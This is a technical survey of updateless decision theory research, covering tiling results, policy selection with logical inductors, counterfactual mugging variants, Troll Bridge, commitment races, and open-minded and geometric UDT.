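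Demski and Garrabrant substantially revised *Embedded Agency* in August 2020, so not all of the current text is from 2018. The announcement, *Updates and additions to “Embedded Agency”*, lists a new distinction between counterfactuals about actions and counterfactuals about observations, and a longer introduction to robust delegation. It does not list the card game, the limit on foresight or the passage on O → A, so these were probably in the original. Donovan's question about thinking everything through in advance predates the revision.

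### Trusting a self one cannot predict

After the passage on O → A, *Embedded Agency* suggests that an agent should be able to trust its future self to pursue its goals intelligently, without predicting exactly what that self will do, and that this is a better aim than choosing every reaction in advance. Demski and Garrabrant call this Vingean reflection. People do it when they plan a driving route to a new city but leave the details until they arrive. Standard Bayesian theory cannot describe it because the theory assumes logical omniscience, and a logically omniscient agent that knows its future self will be rational can work out every action that self will take.

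Earlier attempts to model this kind of trust ran into two problems. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P. An agent that proved such a conditional for every P would therefore prove every statement, so an agent cannot base its trust in its future self on a general proof that its own reasoning is sound. But an agent that trusts its future self for no reason may put off a task forever, always expecting to do it later. The results available to Demski and Garrabrant covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any option above a set threshold.

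The later self also has difficulties, which Demski and Garrabrant compare to those of an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may seem too irrational to have goals, or may think in categories that make no sense to the adult. By choosing the right questions, the adult could make the toddler seem to want almost anything. The later self has a similar problem when it knows the digit is even but the earlier self's plans give equal weight to "odd".

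MIRI notes that the original agent's ignorance also makes it hard to keep that agent in charge of correcting its successor. One response is to make the original agent more capable without changing its values. Christiano proposes doing this by simulating many copies of it in a large tree, each working on part of a problem. The agent would still need to know how to divide up problems without setting off harmful computations.

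### When updateless agents leave themselves alone

*Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), is the most direct later work on whether updateless agents preserve themselves. They say that a property of an agent "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it, and that an agent at one moment trusts itself at another if it would not prefer to modify that other self given the chance. They present their proofs as preliminary sketches.

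Their simplest result is that UDT 1.1, Dai's repaired version, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself. The result assumes that the world is fair, meaning an agent's payoff depends only on what it ends up doing and not on how it came to do it. For any policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it, and fairness makes the two equally valuable. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one calculation chooses the whole policy, and no self has to trust another.

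UDT 1.0, Dai's first version, chooses one action at a time, so it has to rely on choices it will make elsewhere. To show that it too has no strict preference for self-modification, they first assume that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good when considered separately. This coordination assumption rules out cases like the one with the two numbered copies, where UDT 1.0 can go wrong. They call it a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", since the agent ends up trusting itself only because it already believes that its decisions are good.

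Their third theorem reaches the same conclusion for UDT 1.0 with more of the reasoning left to the agent. It needs five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and cannot trigger further modifications.
- Forcing a response by self-modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify oneself and giving that response anyway.
- The agent is certain that it chooses by the rule of UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions the rule will pick.
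- The agent is certain that the response it will judge best for one observation, taken alone, also belongs to the best pair of responses to two observations.
- The agent expects to do at least as well by relying on its future self to pick the best response as it would by naming that response now.

The agent in this theorem trusts a self whose actions it cannot predict, as Vingean reflection requires. But the last assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also requires the agent to reason about its own expectations in ways a realistic agent might not manage.

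In all three theorems, the agent uses one prior for every decision. Its later selves see more of the world but do not become better at mathematics. The theorems therefore leave out the feature that Garrabrant put at the centre of the problem in 2017. Demski and colleagues accept that a realistic result must deal with uncertainty about computations, and they discuss what this would take in the rest of the paper.

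A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent has little reason to honour the commitments those beliefs would recommend. Demski and colleagues want an agent that can recover from a bad prior, and they illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. Omega then asks for $10 if the coin lands heads, and may pay $100 if it lands tails, depending on what it thinks the agent would have done on heads.

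If Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing the same practice tosses, the agent should use them to decide whether to pay. If the tosses suggest a probability h of heads, the expected value of paying is 100(1 − h) − 10h, which is positive when h is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what it saw. UDT 1.1 gets both cases right because it acts on evidence exactly when Omega's reasoning takes that evidence into account. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its computations in the same way, but they do not yet know how to achieve this.

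They also have to say what such an agent observes. Thinking changes its beliefs in ways that a list of known facts does not capture, so they let a policy assign an action to each complete state of belief. But on any given day, a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences. A sentence listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of the sentences it covers, so the inductor would have no probability for its own current state of belief. This problem is more basic than the one Garrabrant had raised, that the first self could not hold a policy covering everything its later selves might work out.

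Eisenstat has proposed a way round this in unpublished work. He adds rules for sentences too long for the inductor to have assigned them probabilities, so that its changes of belief once again count as Bayesian updates on observations. The agent would also have to extend what it knows about the consequences of its actions from short sentences to long ones. In an earlier attempt, in 2023, Demski and Martín Soto produced a version of UDT that Demski and colleagues consider not very good, and they did not get a tiling theorem. Demski and colleagues now conjecture that UDT 1.0 would work with two further conditions. One is that expected values add up properly. The other, which Soto proposed, is that an agent that believes a general claim should believe each instance at least as strongly, however long the instance is.

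## How early the policy should be chosen

### Averaging over similar problems

Garrabrant's post of April 2017 named two obstacles, and Demski asked whether removing one would remove the other. Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) assumes a reliable way to tell what an agent would have received had it acted differently. That alone does not make an agent pay in a mugging decided by a logical coin, because if the digit is even, the agent correctly concludes that paying would lose it $100. Demski therefore has the agent judge strategies by their average results over an endless sequence of similar problems, such as the same mugging repeated on one digit of pi after another. He calls this average decision theory.

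The agent has a finite list of strategies. In each round, it works out what each strategy would have averaged so far. It keeps its current strategy unless another would have done better by more than a small margin, which stops it from switching endlessly between strategies that are about equally good. Demski proves that the agent's own average ends up within that margin of the best strategy's. The proof assumes that the averages converge and that the effects of early mistakes eventually fade.

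If half the digits of pi are even, always paying when asked earns an average of $4,950, as with the coin. If the sequence contains only the even digits, an agent that always pays loses $100 every time, so the best strategy is to refuse. Paying is better as long as fewer than about 99% of the digits in the sequence are even.

So the share of even digits serves as the probability of "even" did in the original problem. An agent that Omega asks for money is in the same situation whichever sequence its designer had in mind. Demski recognised that the sequence plays much the same role as UDT's prior. His rule of thumb was to pick the broader sequence when in doubt, but he did not expect to find a good universal one. When a commenter described the averaging as artificial logical uncertainty, Demski replied that the agent does not pretend to have forgotten the digit, but is more like an agent pretending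 not to know which problem in the sequence it is facing.

### A policy from an early market

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017) uses a single logical inductor at two stages instead of the sequence. Suppose the agent must act on day n of the inductor's market. It first runs the market to an earlier day, f(n), uses that day's prices to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list, and picks the one with the highest estimate. A policy is a program that reads the market's prices on day n and outputs an action, so the agent then runs the market to day n and gives those prices to the policy. If f(n) were √n, an agent acting on day 1,000,000 would follow a policy it had picked on day 1,000.

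The agent also occasionally tries policies at random, which gives the market evidence of what they lead to. The list of policies has to grow, but slowly. An agent that takes the highest estimate from a long list will tend to pick a policy whose estimate is too high. If the list grows slowly enough, traders can profit by betting against all the top-rated policies at once, which brings the estimates down.

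Letting an early market choose the policy resembles "son of X", since that market could in principle pick any program. Demski answers that the useful policies he has looked at are mostly simple and leave the computation to the later market. For example, the policy "take the action with the highest expected utility at today's prices" only has to compare a few numbers.

In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, nobody can calculate the digit by day f(n), so "even" still trades at about 50 cents and the agent adopts a policy that includes paying when asked. By day n the price is near $1, but the agent follows its policy and pays anyway. The same policy can include using the day-n price for an ordinary bet on the digit, which is what the MIRI workshop had asked for in 2013.

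Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The predictor runs the market only to day g(n), which comes before day n. The agent can repeat the predictor's calculation and find out whether the closed box is full. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes gains it the small prize, so an agent that relies on the day-n prices takes both. The predictor learns this and leaves the closed box empty.

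Policy selection does better if f(n) is much smaller than g(n), because the predictor can then repeat the calculation that picks the policy. On day f(n), the agent does not yet know whether the box is full, but the market can already forecast how the predictor will respond to each policy. The agent picks a policy to leave the small prize, and the predictor fills the box. If the predictor requires only 95% confidence, the agent can do slightly better with a policy that leaves the small prize just over 95% of the time.

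Sometimes even the first day is too late to choose the policy. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. A policy of planting looks worthwhile only to an agent that does not yet know it exists, and an agent whose starting axioms already describe it knows on the first day that it exists.

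If f(n) is too small, the early market's prices are close to arbitrary and the agent may pick an absurd policy. If f(n) is too large, the market's prices already reflect the digit when the agent picks its policy. A slower-growing f lets the agent pay on easier digits, but the agent takes longer to reach sensible policies. Demski thinks this delay is unavoidable, because an agent that is updateless about easier facts has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

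Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", though one that solved more problems at once than any other he knew of. It offers no principled way to choose f, and his results describe only what happens in the limit. It also locks the agent into its policy. He would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still be reflectively stable.

A commenter asked why the agent should not add another stage, using day f(f(n)) to decide how to use the prices of day f(n). A later reply pointed out that this leaves the first decision to an even less informed market. Extra stages protect the agent from knowing too much but lead it to make silly decisions more often. According to the reply, nobody can solve the problem in general, because an agent would have to know which facts to learn before it had thought about them.

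### The bridge and the troll

Changing f does not help with Troll Bridge. In this problem, an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses as one of its random trials. The agent is safe if it crosses on purpose, but Demski sketches a proof, based mainly on Eisenstat's ideas, that it will eventually refuse to cross.

Suppose the agent had a proof that crossing ends badly. It would then cross only in random trials, and the troll would blow up the bridge each time, so crossing would end badly. The agent can follow this argument, so it can prove that if a proof exists that crossing ends badly, then crossing does end badly. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that crossing ends badly. From then on it crosses only at random, and the bridge blows up every time, which seems to confirm the belief.

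A small f(n) delays the discovery of this proof. But f(n) has to keep growing for the agent's choice of policy to improve, so the early market eventually finds the proof too. Demski had not checked the details of this argument, and one commenter distrusted it and suggested working out what happens if a trader with 90% of the starting money strongly favours crossing. Demski expected that trader to lose all its money once the proof appeared, at least in an inductor whose prices jump to $1 for anything proved.

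### A race to commit

Wei Dai had seen a danger in this approach when Garrabrant first suggested choosing a program with limited computing time. Dai had proposed something similar, called UDT2, on a mailing list in 2011. He wrote that the first decision could be terrible if the agent had too little time, but that with too much it might learn facts that weaken its position in bargaining. If several people are building AIs, each has a reason to give their AI less time than would otherwise be best, because it could then commit before the other AIs, which would have to adapt. Dai wanted to avoid such a race but did not know how.

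Garrabrant replied that he planned to leave the amount of time as a parameter, which would set the stage of the inductor at which the agent chooses its policy. He hoped to prove that the agent does well if the parameter is high enough and the problems are far enough along in the sequence. He acknowledged that this would not solve Dai's problem, but said it might show what a solution would achieve.

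In 2024 Soto illustrated the race with the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who plans to watch the other and swerve if necessary can expect the other to go straight. Just thinking about what the other driver will do can have the same effect, so each has a reason to commit to going straight before thinking much, and if both do, they crash.

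This is a more serious objection to policy selection than the lack of a formula for f. In a problem with one agent, a designer could try several choices of f and keep one that works. With several agents, the best choice for each depends on what the others use. Demski expected games between policy-selection agents to change greatly if the agents used different functions f, but he did not know what would happen. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the possible designs for agents that can inspect one another as almost entirely unexplored.

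### Who receives the gain

Agent Simulates Predictor and counterfactual mugging both reward an agent for choosing its policy early, but Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (February 2018) distinguishes them by who benefits. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent that leaves the small prize gets the full box itself, which Demski calls all-upside updatelessness. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays gets nothing, and the gain goes to a possible self that it no longer believes exists. Demski calls this mixed-upside updatelessness, and whether the gain is worth the payment depends on the prior.

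The distinction between all-upside and mixed cases matters more when the uncertainty is logical, because an agent's true prior over mathematics is unclear. An all-upside choice is good for a wide range of priors. Policy selection handles both kinds of case in the same way, but Demski thought an agent might need one mechanism with strong guarantees for all-upside cases and a second, rougher one for mixed cases.

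A commenter objected that reflective stability requires full updatelessness, so studying anything less would waste time. Demski replied that updatelessness as originally conceived might be incompatible with logical induction, so researchers might have to give up either reflective stability or full updatelessness in the mixed cases. His example was a mugging that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime, where it is unclear how many of the known shortcuts for recognising primes the agent should use before choosing its policy.

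Nesov's stakes show how much the answer matters. Suppose Omega picks a 100-digit number, asks for $100 if it is not prime, and would have paid $10,000 if it were. As with the digit of pi, paying is worthwhile only if the probability that the number is prime is above about 0.99%.

| What the agent knows when it chooses | Probability that the number is prime | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about primes | 50% | Pay |
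| How common primes of this size are | 0.44% | Refuse |
| Also that the number is odd | 0.87% | Refuse |
| Also that it is not a multiple of 3 | 1.3% | Pay |
| Also that it fails a full test for primes | 0% | Refuse |

The best policy changes three times as the agent learns more, so "choose early" is not precise enough. Another commenter tried to settle how early by looking at how Omega chose the mathematical fact. Demski objected that the agent has no reason to sacrifice money for a world just because Omega considers it likely, and the commenter came to agree that one probably shouldn't pay in a mugging about whether the second prime number is 4.

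The agent also has to judge whether a fact is hard to work out. One commenter argued that if the agent is too weak to prove what the digit is, it is certainly too weak to prove that the digit is hard to find, so it can't rule out that a little more computation would find it. Someone replied that a logical inductor could guess from experience that a digit is hard to find, and the commenter accepted that this might work.

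### What the predictor holds fixed

Appel's *Doubts about Updatelessness* (May 2018) questions whether a mugging on a logical coin is a fair problem. Omega asks for $1 if a distant binary digit of pi is 0, and pays $2 if the digit is 1 and the agent would have paid on a 0. Appel gives this problem to a universal inductor that has run long enough to know the digit. If the digit is 1, a policy of paying on a 0 earns the agent $2 at almost no expected cost, because the agent is nearly certain it will never have to pay. If the digit is 0, the agent refuses to pay. Garrabrant had treated such a refusal as a failure, but Appel considers this pair of results the best possible, because the agent collects the $2 when it is available and never loses the $1.

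Omega might try to prevent this by falsifying the digit when it simulates the agent. But an inductor's traders can calculate the digit in countless ways, including encrypted methods and methods that check themselves for tampering. Omega could not change them all consistently without changing the rest of mathematics. If it changes only the calculations it recognises, an inductor that relies on obscure methods will still believe the digit is 1 and agree to pay, while one that relies on familiar methods will refuse. Omega would then reward only the first because of how they think, which Appel regards as unfair.

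Appel's alternative is to update on everything that stays the same in Omega's hypothetical. Suppose a first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second bit matches it 75% of the time. Omega plays the $1-for-$2 game on the second bit. An agent that always pays when asked earns $0.50 on average. An agent that looks at the first bit and is willing to pay only if it is 1 earns 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625. This works only if Omega holds the first bit fixed when it imagines the second coming out differently. Demski and colleagues later used the same principle in their mugging with practice tosses. The principle is a better guide than a fixed f, but the agent has to know what the predictor holds fixed. Appel's proof also uses ordinary probability, so it does not quite cover logical inductors.

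### The cost of not learning

In 2024 Soto argued that no choice of f can remove the underlying conflict. An agent has a reason to keep its actions independent of the trillionth digit of pi, in case somebody bases a mugging on it. It also has reasons to use the digit, because information helps in many situations that the agent can't foresee. The agent can't resolve this conflict by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would already depend on the facts, and deciding beforehand is just being updateless.

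Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied that updateless agents don't need to avoid information. They learn as much as any other agent and respond to each fact as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that his argument was about whether an agent should let its actions depend on a fact, not whether it should learn the fact. The earlier self still has to make that decision, and may make it badly. Different agents will also start with different priors and may make incompatible commitments. Yudkowsky corrected a common misreading but did not address how much the earlier self should know.

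Another reader suggested updating on computations but not on observations. Such an agent would pay when a mugging depends on an ordinary coin toss and refuse when it depends on a digit of pi. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would lose money only in muggings that depend on logical facts, which the reader expected to be rare. Soto answered that there may be no sharp line between calculation and observation, and that bargaining often has the same structure as a logical mugging. The reader asked for a realistic bargaining case in which logical updatelessness helps, since Soto's examples seemed to show it leading to disaster. Soto's written replies do not include one. The suggestion gives up reflective stability, but Soto's examples make that loss look less serious than Garrabrant had assumed in 2017.

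A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (March 2026), a post about trade between parties who cannot communicate, gives another reason to update on computations. Updateless agents are good at using coordination that already exists between their possible selves. But to start coordinating with a stranger, an agent may have to begin acting on the output of a new computation, such as a contract both parties adopt. Its earlier self could not have taken that output into account.

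### Letting the prior change

In July 2023, Macé, Clifton and a co-author proposed a compromise called open-minded updatelessness, in which an agent may revise some of its probabilities without updating fully on its evidence. One of them later explained that they meant revisions prompted by thinking of new possibilities or by reflecting on how to choose a prior.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024) begins with a mugging in which Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, always because of the same coin toss or the same digit of pi. A UDT agent pays forever, because if the bargain is good once, it is good every time. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if the requests are based on the digit of pi.

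His other example is Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward agents for following ordinary, updating decision theories everywhere else. It works like No-mega. Even if an agent gives Lizard World a probability of one in a million, a reward worth more than about $5 billion would outweigh the $4,950 from paying Omega on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior contains many possibilities like Lizard World, and UDT never discards them. A commenter suggested that worlds with the opposite rewards might cancel them out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel.

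Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning, under which an agent at time t applies UDT with the beliefs it held at an earlier time f(t), and f(t) grows without limit. This is the same f as in policy selection, but applied to observations as well as mathematics. The agent would eventually stop paying if Omega kept using the same coin toss. Demski hopes that if f grows slowly enough, the agent could still learn to pay when Omega tosses a new coin each time. He does not insist on the condition, and mainly uses it to show how easily UDT can fail to learn.

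The obvious objection is that such an agent would want to rewrite itself to be more updateless. Demski answered that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT would not modify itself, a gap he and his colleagues partly filled in 2025. He also thought an agent with a broad prior would see the same problem with learning that he did. In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a critic argued that nobody can tell in general which updates are safe, so researchers should study the particular beliefs and surroundings that humans have. Demski suggested paying Omega only some of the time, and the critic replied that each payment still involves the same choice. A later review of the post recommended keeping a fixed prior for physics but learning about logic in the ordinary way.

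Demski also proposed treating the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega approaches the agent five times about the same coin. The agent has $500 and chooses how often to pay by maximising the product of its final wealth in the two worlds.

| Payments | Wealth if the coin favours the agent | Wealth if it does not | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
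| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) makes this idea a definite rule. The rule divides the prior into hypotheses and calculates what the agent would get under each by updating in the ordinary way. The agent then picks the policy that maximises the product, across hypotheses, of its gains over those amounts.

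Demski's main example is an AI that thinks people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and can soon find out which. Rainbows are worth 100 if people value rainbows, and puppies are worth 90 if people value puppies. In either case, people care just as much about what the AI would have made had the other case been true. Making rainbows in both cases has an expected value of 100, against 95 for making whatever people turn out to value, so UDT makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. Geometric UDT does not, because this policy is worth less under the puppy hypothesis than the policy of an agent that updates. One commenter thought rainbows were the right answer if people really have such values. Demski replied that he wanted a guarantee in terms of people's true values, whichever those are.

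The rule has trouble when two hypotheses have exactly opposite preferences, since no policy can then benefit both. It also changes the answer to the original problem. In the example with five visits, Demski assumed that each world would get nothing if the bargaining failed. Under the 2025 rule, the world where the digit is even starts from what it would have if the agent refused to pay. Paying leaves that world $100 worse off, so the agent refuses if "even" and "odd" are separate hypotheses. Demski had noted this difficulty in 2024 and suggested that the payment might form part of a larger bargain between hypotheses, but he has not worked out what the other terms would be.
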